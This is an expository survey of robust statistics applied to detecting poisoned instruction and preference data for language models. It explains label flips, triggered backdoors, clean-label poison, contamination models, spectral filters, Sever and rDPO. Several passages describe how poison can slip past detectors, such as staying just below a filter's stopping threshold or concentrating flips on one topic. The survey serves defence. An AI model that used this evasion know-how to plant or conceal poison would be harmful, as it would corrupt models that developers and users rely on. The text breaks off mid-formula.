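# What robust statistics says about detecting poisoned preference and instruction data

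## Alignment data, poisoning and contamination models

Robust statistics studies how to draw sound conclusions from data when part of the data is wrong. The field dates from the 1960s, and its standard example is that one extreme value among a thousand measurements can move their average arbitrarily far but hardly changes their median. The training data of language models can have the same problem, but the errors may be deliberate. Developers teach a model how to behave from large collections of examples, which come from contractors, users, public datasets and other models. Someone who controls a small part of such a collection can use it to plant behaviour that the developers do not want, which is called data poisoning. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) counts poisoning among the sources of contaminated data, along with innocent ones such as a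 curator's mistakes.

A defender wants a method that provably finds the planted examples. Robust statistics supplies proofs, but each one depends on assumptions about the clean data and the attacker. Only measurement can show whether those assumptions hold for the examples used to train language models.

### Instruction data and preference data

A language model first trains on a huge body of general text, from which it learns to continue a passage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and gambling law. Another model, trained further on examples of good behaviour, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

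Part of that further training uses instruction data, which are prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. For example, the prompt might be "How can I improve my sleep quality?" and the response might recommend a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that response.

Each example in preference data contains a prompt, two responses and a human annotator's label for which response is better. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation due the next day. One response bluntly advises practice, sleep and less overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single quick run-through, and the annotator marks it as better. Lambert explains that training on such pairs works on whole responses and uses the contrast between them to move the model away from one response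 as well as towards the other.

Neither response in the pair is false or harmful, and another honest annotator might well have chosen the blunt one, so a defender who reads the example with its label reversed would find no error.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

The usual mathematical account of preference labels is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Write y⁺ for the response that the label marks as better and y⁻ for the other. Then

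P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. So at a gap of 1, honest annotators choose the lower-reward response 27% of the time. Clean data that follow this model already contain many labels that look exactly like an attacker's reversals. Real annotators may not follow even this model, since some of their answers reflect no settled preference at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue.

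Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its classic form, fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It starts from a frozen copy of the language model, the reference, and treats the change in a response's probability since that starting point as the reward. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference, the implied reward is β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], up to a term that is the same for both responses and cancels. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

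loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Training minimises the average of this quantity over all pairs. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better response and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.626. If an attacker has reversed the label, the same change raises the loss to 0.765, so training pushes the model towards the worse response.

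In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much reversing a preference label changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model's weights. They use a simplified, log-linear model, in which a fixed list of numbers, or feature vector, describes each response and the model learns only how to weight the numbers. Let v be the feature vector of the better response minus that of the worse one. Reversing the label turns v into −v and changes the pair's contribution to the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the current weights are. A defender can therefore calculate in advance how much reversing each pair would change the gradient, but can't tell from this which pairs the attacker has reversed, because v and −v have the same length.

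### Three forms of poison

A label flip swaps the "better" and "worse" labels on a preference pair. Because it adds no new text to the dataset, checks for strange prompts, broken sentences or harmful content cannot detect it. To detect a flip, the defender needs an independent judgment of which response is better, and must also establish whether that judgment can be trusted.

A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, so developers can test it on thousands of ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in deep networks to a 2017 image experiment that used digital stickers on stop signs as the trigger. In text, the trigger may be a fixed word or phrase, which a defender might find by counting. It may also be a property such as a topic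 or sentence style, in which case no single string recurs in the poisoned examples. A backdoor example may pair a prompt containing the trigger with a bad response in instruction data, or with a flipped label in preference data.

Clean-label poison carries correct labels, which violates the assumption that poison must contain a mistake. Fendley and colleagues define it as poison in which a human labeller would give each altered example the label it already has. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoned images that look to a person like ordinary members of their class, although a trained network's internal representation of them resembles that of an image from another class. Instruction data have no short label to check, so the nearest equivalent is a response that a careful reader would accept as a good answer to its prompt. An attacker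 who chooses which questions a dataset contains can use it to teach a slant even if every answer is accurate.

All of these attacks change only the data. An attacker might instead alter the training procedure or supply a finished model that already contains a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and inspecting the dataset cannot rule it out.

### Testing, identification and robust estimation

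People use "detection" for three tasks that differ in difficulty. Testing means deciding whether a dataset contains any poison. Identification means deciding which examples are poisoned. Robust estimation means computing an answer close to the one clean data would have given, whether or not anyone finds the poison. The survey by Goldblum and colleagues makes a related distinction between defences that look for corrupted examples or models and defences that train in a way that resists the poison.

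An example with one number per data point shows how the tasks differ. Suppose the clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker contributes 10% of the data, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

Poisoning is easy to detect if the defender knows the distribution of the clean data. Across 100,000 examples, poisoning moves the average from 0 to 0.2, while chance alone would move it by about 0.003. If the defender doesn't know the clean distribution, the average can't reveal poisoning, because a clean dataset centred on 0.2 would have the same average. The defender must then look for subtler irregularities in the shape of the distribution.

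Identification fails even when the defender knows everything about the set-up except which examples are poisoned. An example whose value is exactly 2, the centre of the poison, has only about a 45% chance of being poisoned, because clean examples are nine times as numerous and some of them lie there too. No rule can improve on this, since the value is the only information available about each example.

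Robust estimation still works when some of the data are poisoned. If an attacker's additions make up 10% of a large sample, they can move the median by at most 0.14 standard deviations, wherever the attacker places them, but they can move the average by any amount. Kamath gives a general bound for bell-curve data. If a share ε of the values is corrupted, the error of the median is at most a constant times (1/√n + ε), where n is the number of examples. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

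The gap between estimation and identification widens when each example consists of many numbers. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the key conceptual difficulty of the subject: outliers in high dimensions can shift the mean significantly even when they can't be identified individually. A defender with a guarantee of robust estimation may therefore still be unable to identify the bad examples. Yang and colleagues' defence, for example, discards the preference pairs whose reversal would do the most damage, without trying to identify which pairs the attacker reversed.

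### Contamination models

A proof about poisoned data requires a contamination model, which states precisely what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the training set the attacker controls. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, ε = 0.5% means the attacker controls 500.

Peter Huber's model of 1964 is the oldest in current use. Clean examples come from a distribution P, the attacker chooses any other distribution Q, and the learner receives independent draws from the mixture

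(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The attacker may know P but must choose Q without seeing the sample, and can only add examples. This describes an outsider who posts text on the web, or submits entries to an open dataset, and waits for a developer to collect them. Goldblum and colleagues call the first route passive manipulation, which relies on harvesting software to pick up the planted material, and the second active manipulation, in which the attacker sends it directly to whoever assembles the dataset.

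Total-variation contamination lets the attacker remove examples as well as add them. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The attacker may replace P with any distribution within distance ε of it, again without seeing the sample. Huber's mixture is always within that distance, so this attacker can do everything Huber's can and more, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes. In practice, the attacker could be someone who tampers with a collection rule or a quality filter so that certain kinds of examples drop out and others take their place. Fendley and colleagues found that deletion attacks on language models have received little study.

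In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition of strong contamination, the learner requests n examples from the clean distribution. The attacker inspects all n and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points before the learner receives the set. The attacker could be an insider with write access to the finished dataset, or an intruder who has taken over the account that hosts it. Such an attacker can delete the clean examples that would have done most to counteract the poison.

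Malicious noise comes from the theory of learning to classify. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li, who credit the idea to Leslie Valiant, let the learner request examples one at a time. Each example has a fixed probability, here ε, of coming from the adversary, who cannot choose which ones to supply. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct answer, the distribution of the clean data and the learning algorithm's current internal state, but not future draws. A contributor to a running data pipeline is in roughly this position if the platform assigns tasks at random and the contributor can follow what the developers have collected so far. Kearns and Li also mention a stronger version, in which the adversary alters a fixed fraction of the sample in any way, as a fair picture of errors that arrive in bursts. Learning theorists now call this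 version nasty noise, and it is the counterpart of strong contamination for labelled data.

In the label-flip model, the attacker can change only labels. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, assign a penalty of 1/ε to changing an example's label and an infinite penalty to changing its input, and require the average penalty over the dataset to be at most 1. For preference data, Yang and colleagues let the attacker choose up to K pairs and swap their labels, so ε = K/n. The model describes a dishonest labeller who cannot write prompts or responses, or an intruder who can edit only the column of labels. It differs from random classification noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability below one half. Many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to cope with random flips at any such rate, given enough data,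 but an attacker who chooses the flips can put them all on one topic.

These models fit least well when an attacker controls whole annotators. If 200 annotators share 100,000 examples equally, corrupting one of them gives the attacker 500 examples, so ε is 0.5%. If one annotator handled 5% of the examples, corrupting that person raises ε to 5%. The poisoned labels are also grouped by annotator, which helps a defender who has recorded who labelled what, because evidence too weak to flag a single label can add up over several hundred labels from the same person. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats a closely related problem, in which a share ε of the rows or columns of a table takes arbitrary values, as a new and largely open kind of robust estimation. It lists ranking from pairwise comparisons and item response theory, where people's answers to a list of questions form the table, among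 the problems to study. A guarantee for strong contamination still covers corrupt annotators, provided that ε counts every example they worked on.

Annotators can also corrupt preference data without meaning to sabotage the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own views, which standard RLHF can give them an incentive to do.

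| Model | What the attacker may change | What the attacker sees beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | Adds examples until they make up a share ε | The clean distribution at most |
| Total variation | Adds and removes up to a share ε | The clean distribution at most |
| Strong contamination | Replaces any εn examples | The whole clean sample |
| Malicious noise | Supplies the examples at random positions, a share ε on average | Earlier examples and the learner's state |
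| Label flips only | Swaps the labels of any εn pairs | In the worst case, the whole dataset |
| Annotator control | Everything the corrupt annotators supply | Their own tasks, possibly more |

The last column matters less than one would expect, at least in principle. Blanc and Valiant proved that an attacker who sees the sample has essentially no advantage over one who must commit to an attack before the sample is drawn, provided both can make the same kinds of change and the defender can collect a much larger sample. The defender collects m examples, draws a random subset of n and runs the original method on that subset. Hiding the dataset from the attacker therefore gives limited protection.

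Blanc and Valiant's proof, however, needs the size of the full dataset, m, to grow in proportion to n⁴, where n is the size of the random subset. Ignoring constants, 100,000 examples would leave a subset of fewer than twenty. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite a problem of testing whether a bell-curve distribution has mean zero, for which n examples suffice against an attacker who adds points without seeing the sample, but about n^(4/3) are needed against one who sees it first. The attacker's knowledge of the sample therefore still matters when the dataset's size is fixed.

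An adversary who chooses which clean examples to corrupt can be harder to defend against than one who corrupts a random subset. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* They proved that the two are essentially equivalent for algorithms that must work on every possible distribution of inputs. For a known, fixed distribution, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, there is a learning problem in which an efficient algorithm tolerates random-subset corruption at some rate, but no efficient algorithm tolerates chosen-subset corruption at that rate divided by the ratio. They built this problem from cryptographic components, so the result doesn't establish how large the gap is for preference data. But it rules out a general theorem for fixed distributions that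 would extend guarantees from the weaker adversary to the stronger one at a comparable rate.

They also found that the gap is at most a factor of two for algorithms whose output stays the same when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. DPO is not one of these algorithms, because adding a pair together with its flip pulls the model back towards the reference on that pair.

### Representations, covariance and eigenvectors

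The statistics above apply to points in space, so a defender must convert text into points before using them. Whenever a trained network processes an example, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and the list from a chosen layer is the example's representation. If the list has 4,096 numbers, each example is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Examples that the network processes in similar ways tend to lie close together.

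The mean of the points is their centre. The covariance matrix records how they spread around it. It is a square table with one row and one column for each coordinate: the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other entry shows how far two coordinates rise and fall together. For points xᵢ with mean μ, the formula is

Σ = (1/n) · sum over i of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The spread in any direction can be calculated from this table. If u is an arrow of length 1, the variance of the points along u is uᵀΣu. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix only stretches, so Σu = λu. The stretching factor λ, called its eigenvalue, equals the variance in that direction, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest spread. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the top eigenvector is the diagonal along which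 both coordinates increase together. The variance is 1.8 along that diagonal and 0.2 along the perpendicular one.

Poisoned points can increase the variance of a dataset. Suppose a fraction ε of the points is poisoned, and these points have the same covariance as the clean ones but a mean that is a distance D away. The variance along the line joining the two means then rises by ε(1 − ε)D². Papers on backdoors call this increase a spectral signature, where "spectral" refers to eigenvalues. If ε = 0.5% and the clean variance is 1 in every direction, a displacement of 10 standard deviations raises the variance to about 1.5, while a displacement of 2 raises it to about 1.02.

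A defender who does not know the direction must search all of them, and some will show high variance by chance. For 100,000 clean points in 4,096 dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory gives a largest measured variance of about 1.45. The displacement of 10 raises this to about 1.62, which a defender can notice, but the displacement of 2 leaves it at 1.45. The method therefore depends on separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples lie far enough apart in representation space.

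Label flips can be hard to detect from the covariance. If the defender represents each preference pair by the difference vector v from the log-linear model, a flip replaces v with −v, which leaves vvᵀ unchanged. Flips therefore never change the average of vvᵀ and can alter the covariance only by shifting the mean. A small set of flips in scattered directions barely shifts the mean, so the covariance stays almost unchanged.

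### Base rates

Because poison is rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly clean examples. Suppose that, in the dataset of 100,000 examples with 500 poisoned, a detector catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples (its false positive rate). It flags 475 poisoned examples and 4,975 of the 99,500 clean ones, so only about 9% of its 5,450 flags are correct.

The false positive rate is the main reason so few flags are right. With the catch rate unchanged, it would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.5% for half of the flags to be right, and to about 0.05%, or one clean example in 1,900, for nine in ten to be right.

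The detector is poor at identifying individual poisoned examples, so a single flag is not enough reason to dismiss an annotator. It does rather well as a filter before training. Deleting everything it flags removes 5% of the clean data and leaves 25 poisoned examples among the remaining 94,550, which reduces the contamination fraction from 0.5% to less than 0.03%. Whether that is low enough depends on how few poisoned examples the attack needs.

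To test whether the dataset is poisoned, the defender can count the flags. If the false positive rate is exactly 5%, a clean dataset of this size would produce about 5,000, give or take 70, so 5,450 would be overwhelming evidence of poison. But if the true rate on this kind of data is 5.45%, a clean dataset would produce about the same count.

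## Theorems on estimating means and covariances from contaminated data

The strongest theorems about robust estimation concern the mean and the covariance of a set of points. They are relevant to training because each training step adjusts the model using the average of many examples' gradients.

### Why simple averages and medians fail

The example dataset again has 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, and its clean points have variance 1 in every direction. A single poisoned point at distance R from the centre moves the mean by R/100,000, and R can be arbitrarily large.

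The defender can delete points that lie very far from the centre, but this only limits the damage. In d dimensions a clean point lies about √d from the centre, because each coordinate contributes about 1 to the squared distance. Here √d is 64, and nearly every clean point lies at a distance between 62 and 66. An attacker with 500 points (ε = 0.5%) can put them all at distance 64 in the same direction. A check on distance can't flag them, yet they move the mean by 0.005 × 64 = 0.32, while chance alone would move it by about 0.003 in that direction. In general this attack moves the mean by ε√d, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain.

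The median works in one dimension, but taking the median of each coordinate separately again gives an error that grows like ε√d, so quadrupling the number of dimensions doubles it. Suppose the attacker gives all 500 points the value 1 in every coordinate, which again puts them at distance 64. Each coordinate's median moves by only 0.006, but by Pythagoras the 4,096 errors combine to 0.006 × √4,096, or about 0.4, which is worse than the mean's error.

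In the 1970s, John Tukey proposed a better median. It is a point close to the median in every direction at once, including the diagonals. For Gaussian data, its error is at most a constant times ε, regardless of the number of dimensions. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, and for decades the known methods with this accuracy took time that grew exponentially with the dimension. In 1997, Peter Huber complained that existing robust methods seemed unusable even on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

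### Poison that moves the mean inflates the variance

In 2016 two groups independently found fast methods with much smaller errors. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) reduced the dependence from √d to √log d, which is about 2.9 for 4,096 dimensions.

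Both methods exploit the same fact. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction v, those points must lie δ/ε from the true mean along v on average. Their average squared distance is then at least (δ/ε)², so they add at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along v. In the example, δ is 0.32 and ε is 0.005, which gives about 20. The attack that a distance check could not flag therefore raises the variance in one direction from 1 to about 21.

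The attacker may also delete clean points, so the formal lemma needs a condition on the clean sample. Diakonikolas and Kane call a sample (ε, δ)-stable if, in every direction, deleting any ε share of it leaves the mean within δ of the true mean μ and the variance within δ²/ε of 1. A large enough Gaussian sample is stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε). The logarithm appears because the deleted points can all come from one tail. For example, the top 0.5% of a normal distribution (ε = 0.005) lie on average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so deleting them moves the mean by nearly 3ε.

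Now let T be a stable sample in which the attacker has replaced a share ε of the points. If the variance of T is at most 1 + λ in every direction, then

‖mean(T) − μ‖ ≤ C · (δ + √(ελ))

for some constant C. The proof looks at the line joining the mean of the remaining clean points to the mean of the poisoned ones, a distance D apart. The variance of T along that line is the sum of the clean points' own spread, which stability keeps close to 1, the poisoned points' own spread, which cannot be negative, and ε(1 − ε)D². If the total is at most 1 + λ, then D is at most about √(λ/ε). The poison moves the overall mean by εD, which is at most about √(ελ).

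The defender can compute the largest variance from the contaminated data without knowing which points are poisoned. If this variance is small, the mean is accurate, provided that the clean sample was stable and the attacker controlled at most a fraction ε of the data.

### The filter algorithm

When the largest variance is too high, the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues brings it down by removing points:

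1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the top eigenvector v of the covariance matrix and its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is no larger than clean data would give, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project every point onto v and measure how far it lies from the middle.
4. Remove the points that lie too far out, or give them less weight.
5. Go back to step 1.

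The rule in step 4 depends on what the defender assumes about clean data. If the clean data are Gaussian, the defender knows roughly how many points should lie beyond any distance. The algorithm searches for a distance with far more points beyond it than expected and removes all of those points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a distance exists whenever the variance is too large, and that more than two-thirds of the points removed are poisoned. In the running example, the 500 points lie 64 standard deviations out along v, where there are no clean points, so one pass removes them all. The algorithm repeats because more careful attackers spread their points over several directions and distances.

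If the defender assumes only that the clean variance is bounded, some clean points may also lie far from the mean. The algorithm then draws a random cutoff between zero and the largest squared distance and removes every point above it, so a point's chance of removal is proportional to its squared distance. Diakonikolas and Kane apply this rule to the most extreme points along v, among which the poison accounts for at least half of the total squared distance. On average, each pass removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. The version that reduces weights instead of deleting points has a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance, but it can need many more passes.

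Kamath credits Klivans, Long and Servedio with using a similar idea in 2009 to learn linear classifiers. Their filter avoided removing clean points, so its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. The 2016 filter avoids that growth by allowing some clean points to be removed.

After limiting the influence of the most distant points, Lai and colleagues instead use the covariance to split the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. The poison cannot have moved the mean far in the low-variance half, so the ordinary mean is good enough there. They then repeat this inside the high-variance half until only one or two dimensions are left, where the median works. For 4,096 dimensions, this takes about a dozen rounds.

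Detectors for backdoored image classifiers, such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE, also look for poison in directions of high variance.

### The guarantees and the data they need

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues worked out how many examples the filter needs. For each assumption, the table below gives the sample size, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the error. In the last row, the error is the total-variation distance between the true Gaussian and the estimated one.

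| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | Examples needed | For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-like tails, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 164 million |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε | 820,000 |
| Gaussian, unknown mean and covariance | ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε) | d²/ε² | 671 billion |

For ε = 0.5%, the error is of order 0.012 in the first row and 0.07σ in the second, compared with 0.32 for the undefended mean. If the defender knows only what the table states about the clean data, no estimator can improve on the first two error rates by more than a constant factor.

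Real preference datasets are much smaller. The harmlessness portion of Anthropic's public preference data, for example, has 42,537 training pairs, and the joint guarantee for the mean and covariance would require about 16 million times as many. A defender who accepted less accuracy by setting ε to 10% as an upper bound would still need 1.7 billion examples. At that setting, 42,537 pairs would be enough for about 20 dimensions.

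The requirement is so large because the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries when d is 4,096. To estimate it robustly, the filter treats the matrix xxᵀ for each example x as a data point and tests for excess variance among these points, which involves fourth powers of the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran short of memory doing this in their 2017 experiments, which went no higher than 100 dimensions.

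Those experiments also suggest that the formula can overestimate how many examples are needed. With ε = 5% and 100 dimensions, d²/ε² is 4 million. The experiments used 20,000 examples, and the filter's error was almost the same as that of the covariance computed from the clean points alone. But they tested only particular kinds of contamination, while the theorem covers every kind.

Later work needs fewer examples but gives weaker guarantees. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) presents a method that needs a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to d. It estimates the variance in each direction only to within 50%, and ε must be well below 1/√d, which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives evidence that, when ε is a fixed constant, fast algorithms need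 about d² examples even to estimate only the mean, if the error in each direction has to be small compared with the unknown spread in that direction. Fewer examples are enough when ε is smaller.

### The stopping rule on small and uneven data

Even when the defender knows the covariance, the filter can delete clean points if the dataset is too small. A standard implementation stops when the top eigenvalue falls to 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), which is 1.08 for ε = 0.5%. But 100,000 clean points in 4,096 dimensions have a top eigenvalue of about 1.45 by chance, so the filter would start deleting points even though none are contaminated.

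Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, measured the damage. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, a tenth of them poisoned, the plain mean had an error of 2.47 and the standard filter an error of 13.49. The filter had kept deleting until few points were left. They replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where n is the number of points and t, which they set to 10, is a safety margin. This reduced the error to 1.07, about the same as the mean of the clean points alone. So when the covariance is known, the filter can be useful on far fewer examples than the table lists, although chance error then makes up most of what remains.

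Unknown covariance is a harder problem, as the same study shows with data from language models. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means a subject of study. They took the word's vectors from four models, with 384 to 768 dimensions, and tried to estimate each model's farmland mean after mixing in vectors from the other set. Since the true covariance was unknown, they rescaled the data to have the right average variance. Even with the corrected threshold, the filter failed badly on all four models, and it did worse than the plain mean even without contamination. Anderson and Phillips attribute this to the filter's need to know the true covariance. If clean data vary much more in some directions than in others, the filter treats that natural variation as poison.

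Quantum entropy scoring, a related method that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2019, did much better. It scores each point by combining many directions instead of using only the top one. It came close to the clean mean on all four models, but only after Anderson and Phillips made it stop once it had removed a 2ε fraction of the data, a rule that does not come from a theorem. The test was also mild, because the contamination was another sense of a word and nobody had designed it to evade the filter.

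### What stays in the data and what comes out

The guarantees limit the error in the estimate, so poison can stay in the data if it does not move the estimate much. Suppose the attacker places the 500 points at distance 64 but in random directions. Their effects mostly cancel, and the mean moves by about 0.014 instead of 0.32. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that it may be impossible to tell such points from clean ones. They argue that a defender only needs to find the "consequential outliers", those that together shift the estimate.

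By the same reasoning, an attacker who knows the stopping rule and stays just below its threshold can do only limited harm. For 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, Anderson and Phillips's threshold is about 1.52. Random-matrix theory implies that the attacker can displace all 500 points by about 8.6 standard deviations in one direction without triggering the filter. This moves the mean by 0.005 × 8.6 = 0.043 standard deviations, about a seventh of the shift from the undefended attack. But all 500 points stay in the dataset, and a defender who knew the direction could easily pick them out. The limit on harm does not apply to backdoors, which do not need to move the mean far.

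The filter also deletes clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least two-thirds, the number of clean points missing plus the number of poisoned points remaining never exceeds 6ε times the size of the original sample. This limit is 3,000 in the running example, so the guarantee would still hold if the filter deleted 2,000 clean examples and left all 500 poisoned ones in place.

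Among clean points, the filter is most likely to remove the unusual ones. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. On the clean data, the two main directions of variation reproduce a rough map of Europe. The filter removed most of the noise and recovered the map, but it also removed real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset. In instruction data, it could similarly remove clean prompts in a rare language or on a specialist subject. Removal is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the filter may still miss some poisoned examples.

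### Sever: filtering gradients during training

Training follows the average gradient, so a robust estimate of that average can help protect the trained model. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) adds the filter to an ordinary learning algorithm. It trains the model on all the data, computes each example's gradient at the final weights and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by its squared distance along that direction. It removes the examples with the highest scores, trains again, and repeats the process until the filter finds nothing more to remove.

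At the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so if poisoned examples have shifted the model, their gradients must roughly cancel those of the clean examples. If the poisoned gradients are large and point in a similar direction, the full set of gradients has high variance along that direction.

The main theorem about Sever assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for every possible setting of the weights, and that their sample average is within σ√ε of its true value. Then, with probability at least 90%, Sever finds weights at which the slope of the true clean loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus a term for how precisely the learning algorithm converges. If the loss is convex, and so has a single valley, the loss at those weights is also close to the lowest possible. The DPO loss is convex in the log-linear model, so this stronger conclusion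 can apply there. A neural network's loss is not convex, so weights at which the slope is nearly zero may still give a poor model.

Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each. Its error rate was 3% without poison. With 1% poison, the worst of 96 attacks raised it to 7.34% under the Sever defence, and to between 13.43% and 20.48% under simpler defences, such as removing the examples with the largest losses. With 3% poison, the error under Sever reached 13.53%. The classifier had learned to label some of the poisoned points correctly, so these had zero gradient and Sever did not detect them until it had removed others. Adding a third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less on the attacks that had caused trouble.

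These experiments used a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the data in each round. The paper also warns that real data often have a few directions of very high variance, which violates the theorem's main assumption.

The Sever experiments did not include preference data, but we can use the DPO loss to work out how Sever would treat a label flip. In the log-linear model, the length of a pair's gradient is proportional to the probability that the trained model gives to the opposite label. If the model gives the original label a probability of 88%, flipping the label raises this probability from 0.12 to 0.88, which makes the gradient about seven times as long and the squared score about 55 times as large. The flip therefore stands out if the two responses differ along the direction Sever examines. But an honest annotator who chose the less popular response would produce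 exactly the same gradient, and under the Bradley–Terry model that happens 12% of the time for such a pair, so Sever would delete honest disagreement along with the flips. If the attacker flips enough labels on one topic for the model to learn them, their gradients also become short, like those of the hidden points in the spam experiment.

### When most of the data are poisoned

All of these guarantees require most examples to be clean. If only a share α of the data is clean, with α below one half, the attacker can fill the rest with copies of the clean distribution centred elsewhere, making about 1/α clusters. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that any of them could be the true one. More data would not help, because the clusters differ only in location.

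*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives an algorithm for data of which only a fraction α is clean. It returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, an approach called list-decodable learning. If the clean data has variance at most σ² in every direction, the best answer on the list is within about σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors. With 10% clean data, the list has around ten candidates and the best has an error of about 3σ.

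Diakonikolas and Kane describe how the filter can also produce such lists. When the variance along some direction is too high, the algorithm may be unable to determine which end of the data is clean. It then splits the dataset into two overlapping parts, at least one of which keeps almost all the clean points, and continues with both. At the end, each remaining part that is large enough supplies one candidate.

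The defender needs a little outside information to choose between the candidates. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing from a list of m answers takes on the order of log m verified examples, so a handful could be enough for a list of ten. The defender must be certain that those examples come from the clean distribution. For preference data, this means labels from annotators whom the attacker could not have reached.

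## Theorems on learning from corrupted preferences

Several theorems extend robust estimation to preference data by bounding how much worse the trained model can get when a fraction ε of the pairs is corrupted.

### Random flips at a known rate

The easiest case is random classification noise with flip probability ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the defender knows ε and correct the DPO loss for it. Let L be the loss on a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the label reversed. Their method, rDPO, minimises

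[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

This works because the loss of the reversed label cancels on average. Suppose the true label has loss a and its reverse has loss b. With probability 1 − ε the observed label is true and the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε it has been flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. The average numerator is (1 − 2ε)a, and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives a, the clean loss. For the earlier pair, with losses of 0.626 and 0.765, and an ε of 10%, the corrected loss is 0.609 for a true label and 0.782 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted nine to one, is 0.626.

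For log-linear policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights is at most of order

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

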